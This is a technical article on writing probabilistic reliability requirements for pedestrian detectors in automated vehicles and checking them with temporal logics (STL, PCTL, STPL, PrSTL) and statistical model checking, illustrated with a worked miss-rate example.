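# Probabilistic specification of perception reliability and statistical model checking

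## What a reliability requirement for a detector has to state

An object detector is a program that takes sensor output, such as a camera image or the range points from a lidar (a laser scanner), and returns a list of objects with a position and size for each. Automated vehicles use detectors to find pedestrians, cars and cyclists. Most detectors today are neural networks trained on labelled examples, and every such network makes errors. A probabilistic specification of perception reliability states which of these errors matter and how often they may occur, in a language exact enough for a computer to check. In statistical model checking, an engineer samples runs of the system, checks whether each run meets the written condition, and infers from the number of failures whether the system stays within the limit.

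A frame is one camera image or one lidar point cloud, and the detector processes frames one after another. A recorded sequence is a continuous recording, such as one drive. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, use the term for the drives of KITTI and the scenes of nuScenes, two public datasets of labelled traffic recordings. Neighbouring frames of a sequence show nearly the same scene, so a thousand frames from one drive carry much less information than a thousand frames from a thousand drives. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions for which the makers intend the system, including road types, speeds, weather, light and region. Every probability in a requirement refers to an ODD, since "1 in 10,000 pedestrians" has no definite value unless the pedestrians and roads are specified.

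### Why "detect every pedestrian" will not do

The obvious requirement is that the detector finds every pedestrian. A learned component cannot meet it, and no test could prove that it did.

Part of the difficulty is defining "pedestrian". ISO 26262, the main standard for the safety of electronics in road vehicles, assumes that engineers can fully specify every function. Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein (2021) explain in *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* that this is not possible for perception, because rules capture the concept of a pedestrian only partially and in practice the training set stands in for a definition. A requirement therefore has to state whether someone pushing a bicycle, a child in a pram and a worker standing in a manhole count as pedestrians.

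Even with an agreed definition, a requirement of zero misses would reject every existing detector, because sensors have finite range and resolution, and a person in dark clothes at night may leave almost no trace in an image. Testing could not establish zero misses either, since a detector that misses 1 pedestrian in 20,000 will, more often than not, find 10,000 in a row. A usable requirement must therefore state an acceptable miss rate. This fits the definition of reliability that Hoss and colleagues adopt, which is the probability that a thing satisfies its specified behaviour over time and under given conditions. They distinguish reliability, which a detector can have, from safety, which is a property of the whole vehicle.

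### The running example in signal temporal logic

Suppose a car driving in town has a detector that processes 10 frames a second. The probability that the detector misses a pedestrian within 40 m in five consecutive frames must be at most 1 in 10,000 per encounter. A miss (also "misdetection" or "false negative") is a failure to report an object that is present and in scope, as judged against a reference. An encounter is one pedestrian's whole passage through the 40 m zone.

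The number five depends on the tracker, the program that links the detector's reports from frame to frame and keeps track of an object through short gaps. In a scenario from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the tracker drops a stopped car after nine consecutive misses, and five more misses lead to a crash. *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors* (Berk, Kroll and colleagues, 2017) likewise treats an error in a single measurement cycle as mostly harmless, because driver-assistance functions react only to information that stays consistent over several cycles. In the running example, five missed frames leave the car without a fresh report for at least 0.6 s, counted from the last detection before the gap to the first one after it. At 50 km/h the car covers more than 8 m in that time. A real project would derive both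 the five and the 40 m from its own tracker, speeds and brakes.

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for conditions on real-valued signals over time. The example, without its probability, reads:

G(near → F[0, 0.4 s] detected)

In the formula, "detected" is true in a frame if some report matches the pedestrian. F ("finally" or "eventually") with the interval [0, 0.4 s] means "at some moment between now and 0.4 s from now". At 10 frames a second, this window holds five frames, the present one and the next four. "Near" is true when an in-scope pedestrian is at most 40 m away. The arrow means "if, then", and the implication counts as true whenever nobody is near. G ("globally" or "always") requires the whole condition to hold at every moment of the run.

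STL has four basic constructions: a comparison of a signal with a number (here, distance ≤ 40 m), "not", "and", and a timed "until". The formula φ U[a, b] ψ means that ψ becomes true at some moment between a and b from now, and that φ holds up to that moment. The other operators are abbreviations. F[a, b] φ stands for "true U[a, b] φ", G[a, b] φ for "not F[a, b] not φ", and φ → ψ for "not (φ and not ψ)".

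Moving a bracket changes the event. G(near → F[0, 0.4 s] detected) is false if a pedestrian is near in one frame and the detector reports nobody there in that frame or the next four, even if the pedestrian has since left the zone or walked behind a van. G F[0, 0.4 s](near → detected) is false only if the pedestrian is near and undetected in all five frames. It therefore allows a pedestrian to go undetected for four frames, disappear behind a van for one, and go undetected for four more, although the car has had no report for nine frames. The formulas agree while the pedestrian stays in the zone and in view. The running example keeps the stricter first formula, so a recording has to continue for 0.4 s after the pedestrian's last frame in the zone, or the formula may have no truth value there.

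When there are several pedestrians, the formula applies to each one separately, and "detected" has to mean that the detector reports that particular pedestrian. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) adds to such a logic quantifiers over objects ("there exists", "for all") and conditions on the boxes around them. One of its requirements is that if the detector reports a pedestrian with a probability above 0.8, then for the next second that probability should not fall below 0.7, and the pedestrian's box should not overlap another detected box. A computer can check this from the detector's output alone, so a pedestrian whom the detector never reports cannot violate it. The running example concerns such a pedestrian, so checking it requires separate information about who was there.

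### When a report counts as a detection

The requirement has to state how closely a reported detection must match the real pedestrian to count as correct. One common measure is intersection over union, which is the area or volume shared by the reported and reference boxes divided by the total area or volume they cover. It is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that don't overlap. Another measure is the distance between the centres of the two boxes. Hoss and colleagues give typical cut-offs of 50% overlap, as in KITTI, and 2 m between centres, as in nuScenes.

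For a pedestrian, these cut-offs allow very different errors. Suppose a pedestrian fills a 0.6 m by 0.6 m square seen from above, and the detector reports a square of the right size 0.2 m too far to one side. The two squares share 0.24 m² of the 0.48 m² they cover together, so the overlap is exactly 50%, and any larger error counts as a miss under the overlap rule. The 2 m rule accepts errors of up to 2 m, so it would accept a report that places a pedestrian on the pavement when they are standing in the lane. Neither cut-off is wrong in itself, but a probability of 1 in 10,000 means something different under each. Hoss and colleagues note that a fixed cut-off blurs the line between "not detected" and "detected in the wrong place", and will sometimes give pairings that no human observer would make. The rule must also pair reports and objects one to one, or a single report between two pedestrians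 would count for both.

The requirement also has to define its scope carefully, with distances taken from the reference. A pedestrian whom the detector misses has no reported distance, so a zone based on the detector's own measurements would exclude that person. The scope also needs an occlusion threshold, such as a minimum visible share of the body. Every exclusion narrows what the final number covers. If hidden people are out of scope, the requirement does not cover a child between parked cars until the child steps into view.

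### What the labels can support

Hoss and colleagues use "reference" to mean an approximation of the truth from a source better than the system under test. Most often the source is a group of human annotators who draw boxes on the detector's own recordings, so a person hidden from the sensors is usually missing from the reference too. Satellite positioning can instead locate a pedestrian to within a few centimetres, but the pedestrian has to carry the equipment in a backpack, which changes how they look to the sensors. Drones can film people behind most obstacles, but not under trees or bridges.

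*Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026) measured how many objects annotators overlook in four standard datasets. Crowd workers relabeled the datasets, with at least 11 people judging each object, and experts then searched 500 to 600 images per dataset for anything still missing. The original labels lacked 11.1% of visible objects in Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, and 41.5% in KITTI, while the new labels lacked 3.8% and 11.6%. The 41.5% overstates what KITTI's annotators overlooked, since it includes regions they had deliberately marked "don't care". Most of the overlooked objects were small, partly hidden or in crowds. When the researchers kept only objects at least 40 pixels high that annotators identified with high confidence, the missing labels in KITTI shrank to 2.4% of the original number. However, that filter would drop part of the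 running example, because a person 1.7 m tall is about 31 pixels high at 40 m with KITTI's camera.

*From Label Error Detection to Correction* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2025) found that at least 18% of KITTI's pedestrian labels were missing or badly placed. It also tested software that proposes likely label errors for human review, and even the best methods missed up to 66% of the errors. One reason is that the proposals for missing labels come from detectors, so a pedestrian whom both the annotator and the detector overlooked never comes up for review.

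In the running example, let m be the share of encounters missing from the labels, a the failure probability in labelled encounters, and b the failure probability in the others. The failure probability in operation is then p = (1 − m)a + mb. Suppose that annotators overlook 1 pedestrian in 1,000, which is far better than the figures above, though annotators of video have many frames in which to notice someone. Even if the detector never fails on a labelled pedestrian, p stays within the limit of 1 in 10,000 only if b is at most 0.1, so the detector has to succeed on at least nine in ten of the people the annotators overlooked. Labelled data provide no evidence about those people. The missing labels would do no harm if annotators and detector erred independently, because b would then equal a, but small, half-hidden and crowded people are hard for both. If b is 0.5, p is 5 in 10,000, five times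 the limit, and a million labelled encounters without a failure would not reveal it. Misplaced boxes instead inflate the failure count, because they make a correct report look like a miss.

Some researchers try to do without a reference. The idea comes from medicine, where, according to *Silence Is Not Assurance* (2026), Hui and Walter showed in 1980 how to estimate the accuracy of several imperfect tests jointly from their pattern of agreement. If three sensors watch the same places and each either reports a pedestrian or reports nothing, eight patterns are possible. Their shares add up to one, so the data supply seven independent numbers. There are also seven unknowns: how often a pedestrian is present, three miss probabilities and three false-alarm probabilities. The data can determine all of them if the sensors err independently given whether a pedestrian is present. Adding a parameter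 for the tendency of two sensors to miss the same person makes eight unknowns, which seven numbers are too few to determine.

Berk, Schubert and colleagues (2019), in *Reliability Assessment of Safety-Critical Sensor Information*, built a framework of this kind that also estimates dependence between sensors. On synthetic data it recovered the correct reliabilities, provided that the statistical model of errors and dependencies was adequate. They identify checking that model without a reference as the main challenge. Kryda, Berk and colleagues (2021), in *Validating an Approach to Assess Sensor Perception Reliabilities Without Ground Truth*, then compared the estimates with labels for an area covered by five sensors and found that they were of the same order of magnitude. That is encouraging for a method that could use data from ordinary customer cars, but agreement this rough cannot distinguish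 1 in 10,000 from 4 in 10,000. A pedestrian whom every sensor misses also leaves the same record as an empty road, so the estimated frequency of shared misses comes from the model's assumptions.

### Per frame, per object, per encounter, per hour

A miss rate needs a denominator, and the choice of denominator can reverse the verdict on a detector. In a hypothetical test, four detectors each face 10,000 encounters. Each encounter involves a different pedestrian and lasts 50 frames, about the time a car at 8 m/s takes to cover 40 m. A car meets 20 pedestrians an hour in this example.

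| Pattern of misses | Frames missed | Pedestrians never detected | Encounters failed | Failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: a single frame in each of 500 encounters | 0.1% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: five frames in a row in each of 100 encounters | 0.1% | 0 | 1 in 100 | 0.2 |
| C: all 50 frames in each of 10 encounters | 0.1% | 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.02 |
| D: four frames out of every five, in all encounters | 80% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

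Detectors A, B and C all have a per-frame recall (the share of objects in frames that the detector reports) of 99.9%. A meets the requirement in the running example, but C exceeds its limit tenfold and B a hundredfold. Detector D also meets the requirement, although its recall is only 20%. B ranks above C by the number of pedestrians never detected but below C by encounters.

Per-frame recall alone gives an upper bound on the probability of failure in an encounter. Each failed encounter contains at least five missed frames, so with 50 frames per encounter the failure probability is at most ten times the per-frame miss rate. To guarantee a failure probability of at most 1 in 10,000 from this bound, the detector would need a recall of at least 99.999%. Justifying a lower recall requires knowing how misses cluster in time. Multiplying the per-frame miss rates doesn't provide this information,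 because it assumes that frames are independent.

Measures per object can also hide gaps. Tracking benchmarks often call an object "mostly tracked" if the system follows it for more than 80% of its lifetime, a category that Hoss and colleagues describe. A pedestrian in view for 50 frames can count as mostly tracked despite nine misses in a row. Measures per encounter have a different flaw. They give a two-second passage the same weight as a minute of waiting at a crossing, although the long wait offers many more chances for a gap. The same detector will therefore tend to fail in more encounters in slow traffic.

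Approval targets are usually stated per hour or per kilometre. In *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis*, Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues (2020) calculate the expected number of collisions for a car that brakes for stationary obstacles. They multiply the expected number of obstacles on a route, which depends only on the environment, by the probability of hitting a randomly chosen one. In the running example, the same method gives 20 × 1/10,000 failures per hour, or one in 500 hours. A district with ten times as many pedestrians would have ten times as many failures. Berk and colleagues (2017) use a target of one safety-relevant perception error in ten million hours. A detector that only just met the requirement in the running example would reach that target only if at most 1 in 20,000 of its five-frame gaps endangered anyone, which depends on the tracker,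 the planner and the road.

### Misses and false alarms

A detector that reports a pedestrian at every point of the road misses nobody. A bound on misses is therefore of little use without a bound on false alarms. False alarms, also called "false positives" or "ghosts", are reports that match no real object. Most detectors attach a confidence score to each report, and engineers trade one kind of error for the other by changing the score above which a report counts.

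A detector can also meet a limit on wrong reports by rejecting correct ones. Patel and Jung bound the share of wrong reports among those a car detector passes on, and they reject reports whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold. A frame with no accepted reports counts as having a share of zero, so a detector that rejects everything meets the target perfectly. In their experiments, the thresholds that still met the limit under new conditions did so by rejecting most of the correct reports. Patel and Jung therefore publish the share of correct reports kept alongside each target met. UL 4600, a voluntary American safety standard for autonomous products, asks manufacturers for both error rates as evidence on perception.

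Vaicenavicius and colleagues leave false alarms out of their model, in which needless braking makes a car useless but never unsafe. They acknowledge that on a real road it can injure passengers or cause a rear-end collision. For the running example, a matching condition would be G F[0, 0.4 s] not phantom, where "phantom" is true in a frame if the detector reports a pedestrian near the car's path and nobody is there. The limit on false alarms can't be stated per encounter, because a false alarm isn't part of any encounter, but it can be stated per hour or kilometre of driving. The labelling problem also applies here, since some apparent false alarms are real people whom the annotators missed.

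### The failure probability and the confidence in it

In the running example, the limit of 1 in 10,000 applies to the detector's true failure rate in its ODD, which nobody can observe directly. A test yields a bound on that rate at a chosen confidence level. A complete claim states both, for example that with 95% confidence the detector fails in at most 1 in 10,000 encounters. The 95% describes the test procedure. If the team repeated it many times with fresh data, at least 95% of the resulting bounds would be correct. For the same test results, a higher confidence level gives a weaker bound. A failure-free test just long enough to support 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence supports only about 1.5 in 10,000 at 99%.

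When a detector passes a test at 95% confidence, the probability that it meets its limit can be well below 95%. Berk and colleagues (2017) show this with a simple calculation. Suppose that 100 detectors are tested, of which 20 meet the limit and 80 are just over it. If the test passes half of the good ones and 5% of the bad ones, ten good detectors and four bad ones pass, so nearly 30% of the detectors with a "95% confidence" certificate violate the limit. To calculate the probability that a given detector complies, one has to state how plausible compliance was before the test. Berk and colleagues recommend this Bayesian approach.

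Confidence also decreases when an argument combines several bounds. In an example from Vaicenavicius and colleagues, one study shows that there is less than one obstacle per 100 km, and another that the perception system misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 obstacles at the critical distance. Together these give less than one collision per 100,000 km. If each study has 95% confidence, the conclusion has only 90% confidence, because either bound could be wrong.

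## Probabilistic temporal logics and the probability of a whole run

The STL formula for the running example, G(near → F[0, 0.4 s] detected), is either true or false of a single run. The limit of 1 in 10,000 applies to how often the formula is false, so a complete specification also needs an operator that expresses "with probability at least q" and a model or process that assigns probabilities to runs. The simplest such model is a Markov chain.

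### A detector as a Markov chain

A discrete-time Markov chain consists of a set of states, a starting state, and a probability for each step from one state to another. The probabilities of the steps out of any state add up to 1. The chain takes one step per unit of time, here one frame, and the probability of each next state depends only on the current state. Labels such as "near" or "missed" mark the states in which a basic statement is true.

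The chain below describes one encounter, with invented numbers. Each row gives the probabilities of the next state.

| Present state | to detected | to missed | to gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| detected | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| missed | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |
| gone | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The encounter starts in "detected". In "gone" the pedestrian has left the 40 m zone for good, and "near" is true in the other two states. As a simplification, the pedestrian leaves only after a detected frame, so every gap ends before the pedestrian leaves the zone. The pedestrian leaves after each detected frame with probability 1/50, so an encounter has 50 detected frames on average.

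The probability of a sequence of states is the product of its transition probabilities. Starting from "detected", the probability of two misses followed by a detection is 0.01 × 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.0009.

### Probabilistic Computation Tree Logic

Hansson and Jonsson published Probabilistic Computation Tree Logic (PCTL) in 1994. It has two kinds of formula. A state formula is true or false in a state, and a path formula is true or false of a path, which is one endless sequence of states that the chain may follow. The grammar is short:

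State formulas: Φ ::= true | a | ¬Φ | Φ ∧ Φ | P⋈q[ψ]

Path formulas: ψ ::= X Φ | Φ U≤k Φ | Φ U Φ

Here a is a label, q is a number from 0 to 1, and ⋈ stands for one of <, ≤, ≥ and >. P≥q[ψ] is true in a state if the paths that start there satisfy ψ with probability at least q. X Φ means that Φ holds in the next state. The bounded until, Φ₁ U≤k Φ₂, works like the timed until of STL, with a limit of k steps in place of a time interval. F≤k is defined from it in the same way. G can be expressed with F, since "G Φ with probability at least q" is the same as "F ¬Φ with probability at most 1 − q".

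A model checker is a program that decides whether a model satisfies a formula. PRISM is the best-known one for Markov chains. Its *Property Specification* describes a yes-or-no form and a form P=?[ψ], which returns the probability that ψ holds. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) uses the second form to compute how likely a taxiing aircraft is to leave the taxiway.

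To evaluate a bounded until, the model checker computes a number x_k(s) for each state s, the probability of success within k steps:

- x_k(s) = 1 if Φ₂ holds in s;
- otherwise x_k(s) = 0 if Φ₁ fails in s or no steps are left;
- otherwise x_k(s) is the average of x_{k−1} over the next states, weighted by the step probabilities.

Starting from "detected", the probability of reaching "missed" within one step is 0.01. Within two steps it is 0.01 + 0.97 × 0.01 = 0.0197, and within three steps, which is F≤3 missed, it is 0.01 + 0.97 × 0.0197 ≈ 0.029.

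Without a time bound, the recursion becomes a system of linear equations. For F missed, the probability x of eventually reaching "missed" from "detected" satisfies x = 0.01 + 0.97x + 0.02y, where y is the same probability from "gone". The equation for "gone" is y = y, which any number solves, so the model checker first searches the chain for states that cannot reach the target and sets their probabilities to 0. Here that gives y = 0 and x = 0.01/0.03, so one encounter in three contains at least one missed frame.

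When one P stands inside another, the program evaluates the inner one first, in every state, and treats the result as a new label.

### Three ways to write the running example

At 10 frames a second, 0.4 s is four steps, so the natural formula is P≥0.9999[G(near → F≤4 detected)]. The PCTL grammar does not allow this because G needs a state formula as its operand. F≤4 detected is a path formula, because the detector may recover on one path from a state and not on another. In PCTL, every temporal operator must be directly inside its own P, and here F is inside G.

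One way out is to put a counter into the model. The counter goes to 1 when the detector fails to report a near pedestrian, rises by one with each further frame without a report, and returns to 0 at the next report. It keeps counting after the pedestrian has left the zone, as the stricter formula of the running example demands. If the label "missed5" marks a count of five, the requirement becomes a PCTL formula:

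P≤0.0001[F≤T missed5]

T is a number of frames large enough to cover an encounter. In the example chain, the counter splits "missed" into five states. Once a gap opens, it reaches its fifth frame with probability 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. Let f be the probability that an encounter starting from "detected" contains a gap that reaches five frames. A gap opens before the pedestrian leaves with probability 1/3. It then either reaches five frames or ends in "detected", where the encounter continues as before. So f = ⅓(0.0001 + 0.9999f), which gives f ≈ 0.00005, half the limit.

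The result depends heavily on how long misses last. If the probability of a further miss is 0.2 instead of 0.1, f rises to 0.0008, eight times the limit. The result also depends on T. With T = 50, the computed probability is only 0.00003, because more than a third of encounters last longer than 50 frames. The counter helps with the chain's short memory. Because each count is a state, an engineer can give the fifth miss a higher probability than the second, which is realistic if long gaps come from people who are hard to see.

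Another solution is PCTL*, a richer logic in which path formulas can contain other path formulas. P≥0.9999[G(near → F≤4 detected)] is a correct PCTL* formula, and PRISM's property language covers PCTL*. The model checker translates the path formula into an automaton, a machine that reads the path state by state and stores only what is needed to decide whether the formula holds. The checker then combines the automaton with the chain and computes the probability of reaching a failure state. For this formula the automaton is the same miss counter, so both methods give the same probability. With PCTL*, the engineer does not have to build the counter or risk building the wrong one. However, the automaton for a complicated formula can be far larger than the formula.

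The remaining option is to leave the formula in STL and put one probability in front of it:

P(run satisfies G(near → F[0, 0.4 s] detected)) ≥ 0.9999

Defining the probability that a whole run satisfies a property requires no states, only a distribution over runs, and the runs can come from a simulator or from the road. Distances can be real numbers, and frames can be unevenly spaced. Without a Markov chain, however, there are no equations to solve, so the probability has to be estimated from sampled runs.

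### Which runs the probability covers

The probability that a run satisfies a formula depends on how the run begins. In *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021) consider a car that must stop before a crossing if a pedestrian stands on the pavement, and must not stop otherwise. They define the probability that the car satisfies a formula expressing these requirements, given one starting state and one true state of the world, such as "there is a pedestrian". Calculating an overall probability also requires the probability of each true state.

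The same applies to the running example. Suppose that the chain with f = 0.5 in 10,000 describes encounters by day, and the one with f = 8 in 10,000 describes encounters at night. If one encounter in ten happens at night, the overall failure probability is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 8 = 1.25 in 10,000. This is over the limit, even though the detector meets it by day, when nine in ten encounters happen. If one encounter in twenty happens at night, the overall probability is 0.875 in 10,000 and the requirement holds.

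If nobody knows the share of night driving, the engineer can leave the choice between day and night open. The model is then a Markov decision process, which is like a Markov chain except that some choices have no assigned probabilities. PRISM's P≤q[ψ] is true of this model only if the probability of ψ is at most q however those choices are made. Pmax=?[ψ] returns the worst-case probability, here 8 in 10,000.

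### A bound at every state and a bound on the run

Someone who wants to stay within PCTL may be tempted to repair the formula by inserting a second P:

P≥1[G(near → P≥q[F≤4 detected])]

The grammar allows this, but the formula now requires that, in every near state the chain can reach, a report in that frame or the next four has probability at least q. It does not limit the probability that a five-frame gap occurs somewhere in the encounter.

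The example chain satisfies the nested formula for q = 0.9999. In "detected" the pedestrian is already reported, and from "missed" the detector fails four more times with probability 0.1⁴. If the pedestrian instead waits at a crossing, the probability of leaving falls from 0.02 to 0.002 per detected frame, the probability of staying detected rises to 0.988, and an encounter has 500 detected frames on average. The nested formula still holds because the detector's chance of recovery is unchanged. But an encounter now contains five gaps on average instead of half a gap, and the probability that at least one of them reaches five frames is about 5 in 10,000, which is five times the limit set by the requirement on the whole run.

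The run requirement can also hold when the nested formula fails. A detector might never miss anyone except in 1 encounter in 20,000, when low sun blinds the camera from beginning to end. The failure probability per encounter is half the limit, so the run requirement holds. The nested formula fails for every q above 0, because the probability of a report is 0 in the blinded state, however rare that state is.

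The nested formula gives a conservative bound on the failure probability of a whole run, but a useful bound requires a very high q. If the formula holds and an encounter has at most N near frames, the failure probability is at most N × (1 − q), since a five-frame gap could begin at each near frame. With N = 50, q would have to be 0.999998 to keep this bound at 0.0001. The nested formula also protects the pedestrian in the low sun, whose case barely affects an average over encounters, so a team could reasonably require both the formula and a limit on the failure probability of the whole run.

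The same gap appears in motion prediction. In *Toward Verifiable Real-Time Obstacle Motion Prediction for Dynamic Collision Avoidance*, Kurtz and Lin (2018) have a drone predict, for each of the next m moments, a region that contains the obstacle with at least a chosen probability. If that probability is exactly 0.95 at each of ten moments, the probability that the obstacle stays inside all ten regions can be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.95, depending on how the errors at different moments are correlated. Kurtz and Lin use statistical model checking to estimate how likely the obstacle is to stay within its predicted bounds.

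### Probability per run, share of time, expected count

"Bounded misdetection rate" is a common phrase in requirements, and it can refer to quantities that different operators express.

The operator P concerns the probability that a run has some property. Continuous stochastic logic (CSL), the counterpart of PCTL for continuous-time Markov chains, adds an operator S for the long run. In these chains the state can change at any moment rather than only at discrete steps. Abate's *Model Checking for CTMCs* gives a grammar for CSL that includes P⋈q[ψ], S⋈q[Φ], and an until operator with a real-time interval. S≤0.01[missed] means that in the long run the chain is in a "missed" state with probability at most 0.01. PRISM also offers S for discrete-time chains.

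PRISM's operator R gives expected values. The engineer attaches a number, called a reward, to states or steps, and PRISM adds up the rewards along each path and averages over paths. In an example from its documentation, a disk controller loses requests when its queue is full. With a reward of 1 for each lost request, R=?[C≤15.5] is the expected number of losses within 15.5 time units. In a model of a whole drive at 10 frames a second, a reward of 1 each time the counter reaches five would make R=?[C≤36000] the expected number of failures per hour, which is the form that hourly approval targets take.

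The table gives all three kinds of quantity for the example chain and for its variant with more persistent misses. As the chain stands, every pedestrian eventually leaves, so the long-run share of missed frames is 0. The S values therefore come from a modified chain in which the next pedestrian appears one frame after the previous one has gone.

| Quantity | Property | Further miss has probability 0.1 | Further miss has probability 0.2 |
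|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with any missed frame | P=?[F missed] | 1 in 3 | 1 in 3 |
| Share of frames missed | S=?[missed] | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| Missed frames per encounter | R=?[F gone] | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Encounters with five misses in a row | P=?[F missed5] | 0.5 in 10,000 | 8 in 10,000 |

The two detectors miss nearly the same share of frames, but one is sixteen times as likely to produce a five-frame gap. Taken literally, a "bounded misdetection rate" bounds the share of missed frames, which is what per-frame recall measures. The running example instead bounds the probability per run, where a run is one encounter. If a specification says only "rate", a supplier can meet the per-frame bound and ignore the per-run bound.

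Expected counts come closer to the probability per run but can differ from it. If one pedestrian in 10,000 causes ten long gaps and nobody else causes any, there are ten expected gaps per 10,000 encounters but only one failed encounter. The expected number of gaps is never below the probability of at least one, so an upper bound on the expected count can safely replace one on the probability.

### Logics for detector output

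So far "detected" has been a ready-made signal, but with a real detector it must be derived from lists of boxes whose length changes from frame to frame. *PerceMon* (Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021) points out that STL needs a fixed set of signals, so an STL monitor cannot handle arbitrarily many objects per frame.

Dokhanchi and colleagues designed Timed Quality Temporal Logic (TQTL) in 2018 to fill this gap. It has quantifiers over the objects in a frame and functions for an object's class and confidence score. It can also store the present time in a variable, so that a later part of the formula can measure how much time has passed. One condition that Balakrishnan and colleagues monitor, slightly shortened, is

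G ∀id₁ (conf(id₁) > 0.8 → previous ∃id₂ (id₁ = id₂ ∧ conf(id₂) > 0.7))

An object that the detector reports with a score above 0.8 must also have been reported one frame earlier with a score above 0.7. The original formula writes the score as P(id), which is unrelated to the probability operator, and exempts objects near the edge of the image because they may have just come into view. Checking the condition requires no reference data. It detects a gap in detections when the gap ends, as when a missed pedestrian reappears in the middle of the image. It also raises a false alarm when a pedestrian steps out from behind a van, however good the detector is.

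Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic (STPL), the language of *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles*, extends TQTL with operations on regions. It treats a box as a set of points, so a formula can refer to the intersection ⊓ or the union ⊔ of two boxes and compare their areas. Its data stream may combine detector output with reference data, which makes it possible to write the running example with the 50% overlap rule built in. Let r range over reference pedestrians and d over reports:

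G x.∀r (near(r) → F(τ − x ≤ 0.4 s ∧ ∃d Area(r ⊓ d) ≥ 0.5 × Area(r ⊔ d)))

The prefix "x." stores the current time, and τ is the later time, so τ − x is the time elapsed. The formula does not enforce the one-to-one pairing of reports and pedestrians, so a matching program has to pair them beforehand. The logic also assumes that every object keeps one identifier from frame to frame. Its designers note that dropping this assumption would require probabilistic reasoning, which they leave out.

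An STPL formula is therefore true or false of a recording, and the probability goes in front of the formula, as with STL. Evaluating the formula is usually fast enough. Monitoring full STPL is PSPACE-hard, so in practice the running time can grow very quickly with the size of the formula, but a large fragment takes only polynomial time. Balakrishnan and colleagues ran their monitor in a driving simulator, where the condition above took about 7 microseconds per frame with two objects and half a millisecond with ten. A condition on the next 0.4 s is still decided four frames late.

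Putting "∀r" inside P≥0.9999[...] makes the limit apply per recording, because a recording fails as soon as the detector loses any one pedestrian. If a recording contains 20 pedestrians and the detector errs independently on each, a detector that exactly meets the running example has a probability of failing on the recording that is about 20 times the allowed value. To keep the limit per encounter, the specification has to drop "∀r" and define the probability over single pedestrians, each with the stretch of recording in which that person is near.

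## Chance constraints inside signal temporal logic

The formulas so far apply one probability to a condition on a whole run. That suits a test engineer, who has many finished runs to count. A planner, the program that chooses the car's path, must work during the drive from uncertain estimates of where people are, and it needs a limit that applies to each moment of a planned path. Several logics therefore put the probability inside the STL formula, on single comparisons such as "the car is at least 2 m from the pedestrian". A condition that must hold with at least a stated probability is called a chance constraint, a term from optimisation theory.

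### The probabilistic predicate

In 2016 Sadigh and Kapoor, in *Safe Control under Uncertainty with Probabilistic Signal Temporal Logic*, defined a logic called PrSTL. An ordinary STL predicate compares a function of the signal with zero. In PrSTL the function λ also depends on a random quantity α, which stands for something the system does not know exactly, such as the position of an obstacle. At time t the signal ξ satisfies the predicate with tolerance ε if

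P(λ_α(ξ(t)) < 0) > 1 − ε

The probability is over the possible values of α, whose distribution changes as sensor data arrive. Each predicate can have its own ε. The operators "and", "or", "always", "eventually" and "until" combine the predicates' true-or-false results as they do in STL.

Suppose that a car must stop at least 2 m short of a pedestrian. Let x be the stopping point, in metres from the car's present position, and d the pedestrian's distance. The perception system puts d at 12 m, with a normal (Gaussian) error whose standard deviation is 0.5 m. The condition is λ = x + 2 − d < 0, and λ has a normal distribution with mean x − 10 and standard deviation 0.5. A normal variable stays below its mean plus 2.326 standard deviations with probability 0.99, so for ε = 0.01 the predicate holds exactly when

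(x − 10) + 2.326 × 0.5 < 0, that is, x < 8.84

The chance constraint is now a deterministic inequality with a safety margin of 1.16 m. For ε = 0.0001, the factor rises to 3.719 and the margin to 1.86 m.

Sadigh and Kapoor derive the general rule for λ = αᵀx, where x is now the vector of state variables and α has a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. The predicate then becomes

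μᵀx − Φ⁻¹(ε) · ‖Σ^½ x‖ < 0

Φ⁻¹(ε) is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability ε. It is negative when ε is below 0.5, so the second term adds a margin. The margin depends on x because some uncertainties grow with distance. If the estimate of a wall's direction is uncertain, the wall's position is less certain 30 m ahead than 3 m ahead. The points that satisfy the inequality form a convex set, meaning that a straight line between any two of them stays inside the set. Optimisation programs can search such sets efficiently.

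The controller uses model predictive control. At each step it searches a fixed number of steps ahead for the sequence of actions that minimizes the objective while satisfying the formula. It then carries out the first action, updates the distribution of α and plans again. Formulas made only of predicates, "and" and "always" keep the problem convex. "Or", "eventually" and "until" introduce choices, such as on which side to pass an obstacle, and the program encodes these choices in binary variables. This makes the problem NP-hard, so the computing time can grow very quickly with the number of choices.

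In one simulation, a car needs to turn right while another car approaches. If the controller treats the other car's speed as exactly known, the car turns first. With a standard deviation of 0.4 on that speed and ε = 0.2, the car waits. All the simulated examples took less than 2 s to compute each step, but the steps were 0.1 s long or shorter, so the experiments don't show that the method can run in real time on a vehicle.

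### Where other logics put the probability

Jha, Raman and colleagues present Chance Constrained Temporal Logic (C2TL) in *Safe Autonomy Under Perception Uncertainty Using Chance-Constrained Temporal Logic*, a 2018 journal paper. Its basic formula is P(condition) ≥ 1 − δ, where the condition may combine several comparisons at the same moment. "The car is outside every obstacle" can therefore have a single probability, whereas PrSTL gives each comparison its own. The temporal operators have no probability attached, which Jha and colleagues justify by noting that a mission's deadlines are not uncertain and that perception provides information about one instant at a time.

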